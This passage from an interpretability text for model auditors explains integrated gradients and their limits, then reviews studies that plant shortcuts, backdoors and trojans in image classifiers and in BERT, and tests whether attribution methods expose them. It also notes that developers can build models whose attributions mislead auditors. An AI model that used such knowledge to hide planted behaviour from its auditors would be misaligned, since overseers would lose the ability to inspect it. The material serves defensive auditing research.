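The exact sum also doesn't guarantee that the labels are right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of removing it, but the label would leave out part of the reason for that effect. Similarly, a planted loyalty that matched nothing in the library could be missed because it was left in the remainder or included under a harmless concept's label.

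## Integrated gradients and the limits of its guarantees

Auditors usually receive networks that nobody trained for attribution, so they must use ordinary gradients, which can be zero even when an input matters a great deal. Integrated gradients are meant to solve this problem and come with mathematical guarantees, but these guarantees imply little about how a network behaves near the input.

### Saturation

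Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to illustrate the problem. Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is also 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Saturation occurs when the output has levelled off and small changes to the input no longer affect it. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, observed it in the image classifier Inception V4 by gradually turning a black image into a photograph. The output for the correct class rose early, then flattened, and was barely changing by the time the photograph was complete. The gradient at the photograph therefore misses most of what produced the prediction.

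### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients start from a baseline x′ and follow a straight line to the input x. The score of input i is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point in brackets moves from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along this path, so the formula is gradient × input with the average gradient instead of the gradient at the input.

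In the saturation example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the full change in the output.

A computer approximates the integral with m evenly spaced points. At each point, it runs a forward pass on the interpolated input and a backward pass to get the gradients for all inputs at once. It averages the m gradients and multiplies the average by x − x′. With five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0), the gradients in the example are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 0.8. With 25 points, the score is 0.96.

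The exact scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum and adding more points if it is off. They usually needed 20 to 300 points to come within 5%, and up to 1,000 for a translation system. That takes far more computation than one backward pass, but less than removing the 10,000 pixels of a small image one at a time.

Averaging doesn't correct every error of gradient × input. In the small network from the first section, y = ReLU(2a − b), gradient × input assigned a score of 6 to a at a = 3 and b = 1, although removing a lowers y by only 5. On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), 2a − b is positive past the origin, so the gradients stay at 2 and −1, and integrated gradients also assigns 6 to a and −1 to b.

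At a = 0.4 and b = 1, 2a − b is negative along the whole line, so both scores are 0 again, even though removing b would raise y to 0.8. Integrated gradients shrink a and b together, so the line never comes near the point where b is 0 and a is still 0.4, and the scores can't reflect what happens there.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that distinguished the faults of an attribution method from those of the network or from the side effects of damaging the input. They therefore began with axioms, which are properties that any good method should have. In the table, $A_i(F)$ is the score of input i for a network F, with the input x and the baseline x′ fixed.

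| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output from the baseline | $\sum_i A_i(F) = F(x) - F(x')$ |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their scores | $A_i(\alpha F + \beta G) = \alpha A_i(F) + \beta A_i(G)$ |
| Sensitivity (a) | If only one input differs from the baseline and the output changes, that input has a nonzero score | If $x_j = x'_j$ for all $j \neq i$ and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, then $A_i(F) \neq 0$ |
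| Sensitivity (b) | An input that never affects the output scores zero | If $\partial F/\partial x_i = 0$ everywhere, then $A_i(F) = 0$ |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function have the same scores | If $F(z) = G(z)$ for all $z$, then $A_i(F) = A_i(G)$ |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines have equal scores | If swapping inputs i and j never changes F, $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then $A_i(F) = A_j(F)$ |

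Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slopes along a line recovers the total change. Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that the original paper stated this too broadly. The Cantor staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so its integrated gradient is 0 even though the function rises by 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose steepness is bounded and whose gradient exists almost everywhere along the line. Common deep networks usually meet these conditions.

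Gradient × input violates sensitivity (a), as the saturation example shows. DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance. Consider these two networks:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The two networks produce the same output for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attribute 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second.

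Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the axioms single out their method. They said that only path methods, which add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input, satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, and that among these only the straight path preserves symmetry.

Neither claim holds as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the first to a cost-sharing theorem from economics, which assumes that higher demand never lowers the total cost. A network's output can fall when an input rises, so the theorem does not apply. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom that rules out negative scores when the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. On the second claim, Lerma and Lucas found curved paths that also preserve symmetry, although they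 see no reason to prefer them.

Averages over several paths can satisfy the axioms too. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give x₁ the full score of 1, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight path from the baseline. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs from baseline to final value one at a time and averages over every possible order. Whichever input switches second causes the whole change, so each input scores 1/2. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, works this way. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". The axioms rule out some bad methods, but Wang and colleagues note that they may not be enough to make an explanation useful.

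### Choosing the baseline

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness for any baseline, but changing the baseline can completely change the individual scores. The following table shows the scores for y = ReLU(2a − b) at a = 3 and b = 1, where the output is 5.

| Baseline for a and b | Output at the baseline | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
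| 3 and 0 | 6 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

In every row, the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. But b's score can be negative, zero or positive. It is positive in the last row because b is 3 in the baseline, and lowering it to 1 helps raise the output.

A baseline of zero often represents absence poorly. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so it is not a neutral value. If a patient's recorded level were zero, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ would make its score zero too, even if the model had predicted danger because of that level.

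The same happens with images. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale score zero, however much the classifier relies on them. The factor responsible, the difference between the input and the baseline, also kept the bird visible in the randomisation tests. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour.

Even the encoding of the image can affect integrated gradients. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two equivalent digit classifiers, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. A baseline of zero is a black image for the first and a white image for the second, so integrated gradients produce different maps. The maps agree when both classifiers use a black image as the baseline.

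Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline with an output near zero and no content of its own. The baseline must lack content because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and if that photograph were the baseline, the attributions might reflect the microscope. For text, they use all-zero embeddings. These correspond to no word, but training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so zero is a natural limit.

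Other baselines also have drawbacks. A blurred copy of the image favours fine detail, because smooth areas barely change when blurred. Random noise can match some pixels by chance. Expected gradients average over many baselines, often drawn from the training data, but someone still has to choose the distribution. *FRInGe* (2026) describes the choice of baseline as a recurring practical problem. An auditor should therefore treat the baseline as part of the question and report it with the scores.

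### The same score for opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods with both completeness and linearity can do no better than guessing at how a network behaves near an input.

You can't tell from an integrated gradients score alone whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Suppose f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², with x = 1 and a baseline of 0. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so completeness gives x a score of 1 in each. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1, so raising x to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.88.

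A more refined method that kept the axioms would not help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that if a function depends on only one input, completeness and sensitivity (b) are enough to fix that input's score at f(x) − f(x′).

Conversely, a function that equals x near 1 but equals −4 at 0 gets a score of 5, although it is identical to f near the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the general problem as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value and the others stay fixed. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the score φ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability h(φ). Two numbers describe how well this works:

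- The specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis, 1 − h(φ), among all networks for which it is true.
- The sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it, h(φ), among all networks for which the alternative is true. (This is the statistical term and has nothing to do with the sensitivity axioms.)

A perfect test has a value of 1 for both. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always rejecting gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. In general, guesses that ignore the score give two numbers that add up to 1. The theorem states that, for any complete and linear method and any way of using its scores,

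$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

The theorem assumes that at least part of the baseline lies more than δ away from the feature's value. An all-zero baseline usually does, unless the feature is close to zero. The theorem also assumes that the possible networks include functions with either behaviour within δ of the feature's value and straight-line pieces outside that range. ReLU networks of moderate size can compute such functions.

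The proof constructs two networks that behave differently near an input but have the same score. For example, with an input of x = 1, a baseline of 0 and δ = 0.1, one network outputs x between 0.9 and 1.1, and the other outputs 2 − x. The first rises and the second falls, but both equal 1 at x = 1. Between the baseline and 0.9, each network's output is a straight line that starts at 0. The first line has a slope of 1, and the second needs a slope of about 1.22 to reach 1.1 at x = 0.9. By completeness, both networks have a score of 1 − 0 = 1. If both output 6 at the baseline instead, both scores are −5, and any other score can be produced the same way.

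Linearity extends the construction to networks with many features. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Let r be the probability that the user rejects the null hypothesis after seeing a score of 1. The rising network means the specificity is at most 1 − r, and the falling network means the sensitivity is at most r, so their sum can't exceed 1.

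The plain gradient answers this kind of question correctly if δ is small enough. It fails under saturation because it only describes what happens close to the input. Integrated gradients fail here because their scores also depend on what happens far from the input, at the baseline.

### Average cases and real networks

The theorem covers the worst case, and real networks might be easier, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found frequent errors on average, even in a very simple family of functions. One example is ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. When scores are averaged over baselines centred on zero with a mean square between 0.5 and 1, a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope more than a quarter of the time.

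They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tables of data, such as credit applications, and three sets of images. For 20 test examples per network, they changed individual features by up to 10% of their range and recorded the output. They checked whether the scores predicted which direction raised the output and which features had an unusually large effect.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. The choice of baseline affected the results for integrated gradients, but nothing indicated in advance which baseline would work better. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the outputs near the input) sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but those tests used single pixels, which usually have very little effect, so they are weak evidence about larger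 regions.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem means that users can't settle a question about local behaviour from a score alone. They also need to know something else about the network, such as that it is linear, in which case the scores are exactly right.

It also doesn't cover the effect of moving a feature to its baseline value. Completeness and linearity give that effect exactly if features do not interact, but the score can be wrong if they do.

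Scores can also help researchers decide what to investigate. Sundararajan and colleagues studied a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, and based on the scores, it appeared to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule had identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to a design flaw that made the network treat atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds identically. The chemistry example is stronger evidence than the finding about "charles", which rests on the scores alone.

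Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the task and then querying the network directly. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by ε or more. The auditor can run the network at n random points in that range and report an effect if any of the outputs change. This test never reports an effect when there is none. If the network's slope never exceeds L, its sensitivity is

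$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five forward passes are enough for a sensitivity above 90%, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 forward passes for ten pixels of a watermark. A method can also avoid the theorem by optimising the user's task directly, as *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) does.

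This advice works best for an auditor who already has a suspicion and so knows which features to vary. An auditor without one could use high scores to choose what to test. But a low score doesn't show that the network ignores a feature, so an auditor who skips low-scoring features could miss the behaviour.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Even a perfect attribution method can mislead if the auditor asks it to explain the wrong number. Many methods start the backward pass from a logit, but a network's predictions depend only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every logit $f_i(x)$. The softmax then gives

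$$\frac{e^{f_i(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},$$

because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels. All the probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of g. Since g can be any function, the gradient of a single logit can be anything at all.

For example, suppose a classifier has two classes with logits 2x₁ and 0, so its predictions depend only on x₁. Adding 5x₂ to both logits changes no prediction. But at x₂ = 1 with a baseline of zero, gradient × input and integrated gradients both give x₂ a score of 5 for the first logit. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the old and new logits are different functions even though the classifiers make the same predictions.

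Training doesn't remove the ambiguity either, since the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could produce models that agree near an input but have very different logit gradients.

In practice, logit gradients often highlight relevant parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, by training some networks to strengthen this implicit model and others to weaken it. Strengthening it made the gradients better at finding pixels that could be deleted without hurting accuracy, and weakening it made them worse.

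More surprisingly, gradients from the strengthened networks identified an ordinary network's expendable pixels better than that network's own gradients did. A map from a different network can apparently do well in a deletion test because it reflects what the objects look like.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to explain predictions. One alternative is to start the backward pass from the difference between two logits, where g cancels. For "The key to the cabinets are", this means explaining the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Starting from the loss also removes g, but the loss's gradient is close to zero when the network is very confident in the right answer. Saturation then returns, and a little noise can dominate the scores.

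None of these choices protects against deliberate deception, because developers can build models that perform normally but give misleading attributions.

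## X-ray classifiers trained to rely on a planted shortcut

Attributions can also mislead an auditor when nobody is trying to deceive. Neural networks often learn shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have no connection to the task. For example, one network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner that took the X-ray. If the test images contain the same shortcut, the network scores well on them and the fault goes unnoticed.

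Researchers have used attribution to expose several shortcuts, including one in a classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them. But they often suspected the shortcut beforehand. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attribution methods would help someone who didn't know what to look for.

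### Planting a shortcut and confirming it

The researchers used three datasets: hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added an artificial signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only. In the hand X-rays, that class was the pre-puberty group, so a network could learn that an X-ray with a tag belonged to that group.

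To confirm that a network had learned this, Adebayo and colleagues intervened. They took images that had no tag and that the network placed in some other group, added the tag, and counted how often the prediction switched:

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{prediction is pre-puberty with the tag} \mid \text{prediction is another group without it}).$$

A network counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class. So adding the tag to 100 such X-rays changes more than 85 predictions to pre-puberty in a spurious network and fewer than 10 in a normal one.

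### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

The maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues compared them using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomisation tests. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

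| Measure | What it compares | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty network's map of a tagged image, and a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown signal | Faulty and normal networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, between networks | Faulty and normal networks' maps of a tagged image | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
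| False alarm, against the tag | Normal network's map of a tagged image, and a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

An auditor who suspects the tag can look at the maps for tagged X-rays, and the first row suggests that they would highlight the tag. Guided backpropagation did best here, even though it failed the randomisation tests.

But the last row shows that the maps also highlighted the tag when the network did not use it. For the plain gradient, the maps' similarity to the tag was 0.65 in faulty networks and 0.56 in normal ones. On the dog photographs, the similarity was higher in normal networks (0.76) than in faulty ones (0.71). As in the randomisation tests, a conspicuous object can stand out in the maps of guided backpropagation and integrated gradients whether or not it affects the prediction.

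In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) found the same problem with guided backpropagation on chest X-rays. They added a signal (tags, bright lines or obstructions) to between 0% and 100% of the training images that showed an enlarged heart. They measured what share of the signal's pixels were among the 10% with the highest scores. For guided backpropagation, this share was similar whether or not the classifier relied on the signal. SHAP did best among the methods that work on an ordinary classifier, though it did poorly on the bright lines. Attri-Net, a classifier designed to produce its own maps, had the most balanced results. Both evaluations used the known location of the signal, so neither shows that a person would have noticed it unprompted.

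An auditor who sees a highlighted tag still has to test whether the classifier relies on it, for instance by pasting the tag onto other X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the shortcut this way. The test needs one extra forward pass per image and no attribution map, so attribution worked best in the cases where an auditor could most easily do without it.

The blurred background was much harder to detect. Even on blurred images, the similarity between the faulty networks' maps and the correct region was only 0.13 to 0.21 for the hand X-rays and at most 0.35 for the other datasets. Another table in the appendix lists 0.49 to 0.92 for the same kind of network under a different measure name. The discrepancy is unexplained, so the exact size of the failure is uncertain. A map also seems a poor way to show this kind of shortcut, because even if it marked the entire background, a viewer could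 easily conclude that the network was using something in the background without thinking of its sharpness.

### What 200 people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants judged dog-breed classifiers, not X-ray classifiers, and rated how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals, but not the other.

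Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a user-specified concept. To test for a hospital tag, the user collects images with tags and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of other images, which gives a direction d for the concept. If g is the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the activations, then g · d estimates how fast the logit would rise if the activations moved along d.

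The median ratings were:

| Shown to participants | Normal classifier, not told | Normal classifier, told | Faulty classifier, not told | Faulty classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who were warned about possible signals and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier. The warning alone did not help, since participants who received it but saw only predictions still gave the classifier a 4.

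The explanations had some effect on people who had not received the warning. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, their median rating was 4 for the normal classifier and 3 for the faulty one. This suggests slight suspicion, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a reviewer who feels neutral about a faulty medical model may well approve it. The influential training images lowered the normal classifier's rating too, so they seem to have made people more cautious in general.

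TCAV's success depends on someone thinking of the right concept to test. On hand X-rays, it revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only anatomical concepts such as the wrist, the scores of faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. They also tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses those as concepts so that nobody has to name them. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

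### Comparing a suspect network with normal ones

I expect a method that can't reveal an unknown signal to have a high unknown-signal score. Adebayo and colleagues likewise explain that when the score is high, the maps are unlikely to alert anyone to the signal.

The similarity was high for guided backpropagation, at 0.75, but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, which is weak on the paper's own scale. The maps of untagged X-rays therefore differed between faulty and normal networks, and the scores alone don't show that these methods give no sign of an unknown tag.

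The conclusion could still be right, because maps can differ for harmless reasons. Two normal networks trained from different random weights will learn somewhat different features. If their maps also had a similarity of about 0.37, the difference would not be evidence of a fault. The unknown-signal measure doesn't compare normal networks with each other.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, did include it. They trained 12 normal image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds and gave each suspect network an anomaly score:

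$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from the suspect's map to the normal maps}}{\text{average distance between the normal maps}}.$$

If the suspect's map is on average 0.6 away from the normal networks' maps, and those maps are on average 0.4 away from each other, the score is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A method detected a suspect if the suspect's average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than that of every normal network.

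Integrated gradients detected all four networks trained with a spurious cue, the number of the correct class printed in the corner of some training images. The 50 photographs did not contain the cue, so an auditor with suitable normal networks can sometimes detect a fault without seeing what triggers it. But integrated gradients detected only one of six networks with a backdoor, a planted rule that makes the network misclassify images containing a particular trigger. Guided backpropagation detected four of the six but only two of the four networks with the spurious cue. In the main results, no method detected the network trained on photographs with blurred faces or the three trained without any images of one class.

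The backdoors were much easier to find when the images contained the trigger. Denain and Steinhardt mixed such images with ordinary ones and compared their anomaly scores. With each of the four attribution methods, a randomly chosen image with the trigger scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one at least 94% of the time. This would help an auditor who had a large collection of images and suspected that a few contained a trigger.

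All of this requires normal networks, so an auditor who has only the suspect network has nothing to compare its map to. Training new networks on the same data wouldn't necessarily help, since they could learn the same shortcut. Data from another hospital might not contain the tag, but then the maps could differ for many other reasons. Denain and Steinhardt acknowledge that normal networks are not always available, especially for a large new model. Their own test was also fairly easy, because real networks differ in more than their random seeds.

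### A detector trained on heatmaps

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly to the 2022 study by asking whether the maps contain evidence of a shortcut, even if people can't see that evidence. For each of three artificial signals (a small square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks to classify computer-generated shapes. They then trained a separate classifier, the detector, to distinguish faulty from normal networks using integrated gradients maps from 70 networks of each kind, and measured its accuracy on maps from the remaining 60.

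On the simple dataset dSprites, the detector was right 80% of the time for the square, 83% for the stripe and 72% for the noise, compared with 50% for guessing. On a second dataset, 3dshapes, its accuracy was 99% to 100%, and it stayed above 98% even for images that had no signal and belonged to classes the signal had never accompanied. Cardozo and colleagues saw no clue in these maps that would be obvious to a human viewer.

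The idea comes from information theory. With a perfect detector, the average loss in bits would be

$$1 - D_{\text{JS}}(\text{maps of faulty networks},\ \text{maps of normal networks}),$$

where the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 if the two sets of maps follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real detectors fall short of this, so the paper reports accuracy instead.

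Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier measures. In a toy task, they compared an ideal method, whose maps marked exactly what each network used, with one that produced random noise. The unknown-signal similarity was 0.991 for the ideal method and 0.996 for the noise. An SSIM of 0.37 or 0.75 is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from the same images and methods.

These results are good evidence that the maps contain information about unknown shortcuts, at least for simple images. But the detector needed a training set of 140 correctly labelled networks, half of which had the shortcut it was supposed to detect. An auditor who could build that training set would already know what to look for. A detector trained on many shortcuts might recognise a new one, but this experiment used the same signal for training and testing each time.

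### Shortcuts in text

Text is a somewhat easier case, because an auditor can read the highest-scoring words without knowing in advance which of them is suspicious. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested this with short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They invented new words, written here as #0 and #1, and planted three kinds of rule:

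- **Single word:** #0 or #1 alone determines the label.
- **Word in context:** #0 or #1 determines the label only if another special word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both words are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They added enough examples with the shortcut to make each dataset 20% larger. Models trained on the enlarged datasets classified at least 99.7% of new shortcut examples correctly, while models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance level. This confirmed that the models trained with the shortcut used the planted words.

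The test was whether those words ranked highest by attribution. Precision is the share of top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut, counting only the top word for a one-word shortcut and the top two for a two-word shortcut. The table gives precision on short film reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. "Gradient length" is the length of the gradient with respect to a word's embedding.

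| Model and method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Gradient length was the best method for BERT but a poor choice for the LSTM. On BERT, its precision was 0.87 to 1.00 across all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. On the LSTM, it usually found only one word of a pair. To find both words of the ordered pair in Wikipedia comments, a reader would have to go through an average of 13 words in the LSTM's ranking, compared with 2 in BERT's.

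Small choices in how the scores were computed also mattered. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, reduced precision on single words in short reviews from 0.99 to about 0.4, although both scores come from the same backward pass. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline did no better on BERT than gradient × input. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline mostly helped, but still scored well below gradient length.

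This is more encouraging than the X-ray result, because someone reading the two top-ranked words for BERT would nearly always see the planted ones. But every test example contained the shortcut, and invented words are easy to notice. Bastings and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. An auditor would still need a text containing the shortcut, and would have to choose a method without knowing which one suits the model.

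### Triggers that the auditor has not seen

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested both situations, with and without images of the trigger, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans (backdoors) in an image classifier. Four used a small picture as the trigger, such as a smiley that made the classifier label any photograph "bullfrog". Four used a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four used an everyday object, such as a fork that made the classifier answer "cicada".

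For the attribution test, the researchers ran 16 methods on two networks, using images that contained one of the small pictures, and measured how closely each map matched the area of the small picture. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and reruns the forward pass, consistently did better than an edge detector. The plain gradient and four other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average. Denain and Steinhardt interpret this benchmark less harshly, noting that most methods located the trigger approximately. That may be enough for a person looking at the map, but the edge detector would be about as useful to them.

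Feature synthesis creates a new image, or a patch to paste into one, and changes it step by step to raise the output for a chosen class, so it doesn't need an image of the trigger. Many of these methods compute a new gradient at every step, as in training, rather than relying on a single gradient to predict a large change.

The researchers showed the resulting images to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people using images from the best single method were right 49% of the time. None of the methods worked for the style triggers. The researchers also made the test easier by giving the methods the class each trojan led to. An auditor of this classifier would have 1,000 classes to search.

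*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from a follow-up competition. Entrants had to identify four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries named all four, and both compared the trojaned classifier with a clean one.

One of the two was *TextCAVs* (2024), a version of TCAV that needs only a concept's name, not example images. It uses CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, to turn a word into a direction in the classifier's activations. A language model supplied a list of candidate words, and the method ranked them by how much more sensitive the trojaned classifier was to each word than the clean classifier was. A gradient-based method can therefore find a trigger that nobody has identified beforehand, if the trigger is on the list and a clean classifier is available.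 The clean classifier was easy to obtain here because the trojans had been added to an existing classifier with a little extra training. An auditor with a copy of a model from before its last stage of training could make a similar comparison.

The style triggers remained difficult even with the new methods. Like the blurred background, a style affects the whole image and is harder to name than an object.

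Researchers have also found a shortcut that nobody planted by searching for concepts. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) examined a classifier that labels notes on chest X-rays by whether they report a problem. Its method, BEE, linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding", probably because notes about healthy patients often mention the examination without naming a disease. When the researchers added the phrase to every note, the classifier's accuracy rose by 2.1% on notes about healthy patients and fell by 2.2% on notes that reported a problem. The average effect was small, but the classifier also gave the label "no finding" to a sentence stating that both the examination and the X-ray had found disease.

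## Attribution patching in language models

Attribution to words or pixels shows which part of an input affected the output, but not which part of the network was responsible. To find that part in a language model, researchers often copy activations from one prompt's forward pass into another's. This takes a forward pass for every activation they test, so they also use gradients to estimate the results. They can check any estimate by making the swap and measuring its actual effect.

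### Swapping one activation at a time

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at every token position. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to the stream, and later layers take the sum as input. GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

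Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains the swapping method, activation patching, with a task called indirect object identification. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", so the right answer becomes "John". The output of interest is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". To test one component:

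1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store all its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, which should be negative.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the component's activation with the stored one from the clean prompt.
4. Let the later layers continue from there, and record how much the logit difference has risen.

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If swapping one head's output raises it from −3 to 2, that head probably carries most of the information about which name to give. A rise to 0 is harder to interpret, because a swap that merely destroyed the model's preference between the names would have the same effect.

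Nanda swapped the residual stream at each layer and position. In the early layers, only the swap at the second "John" had an effect. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last word of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. So attention heads in those layers must carry the information from one position to the other.

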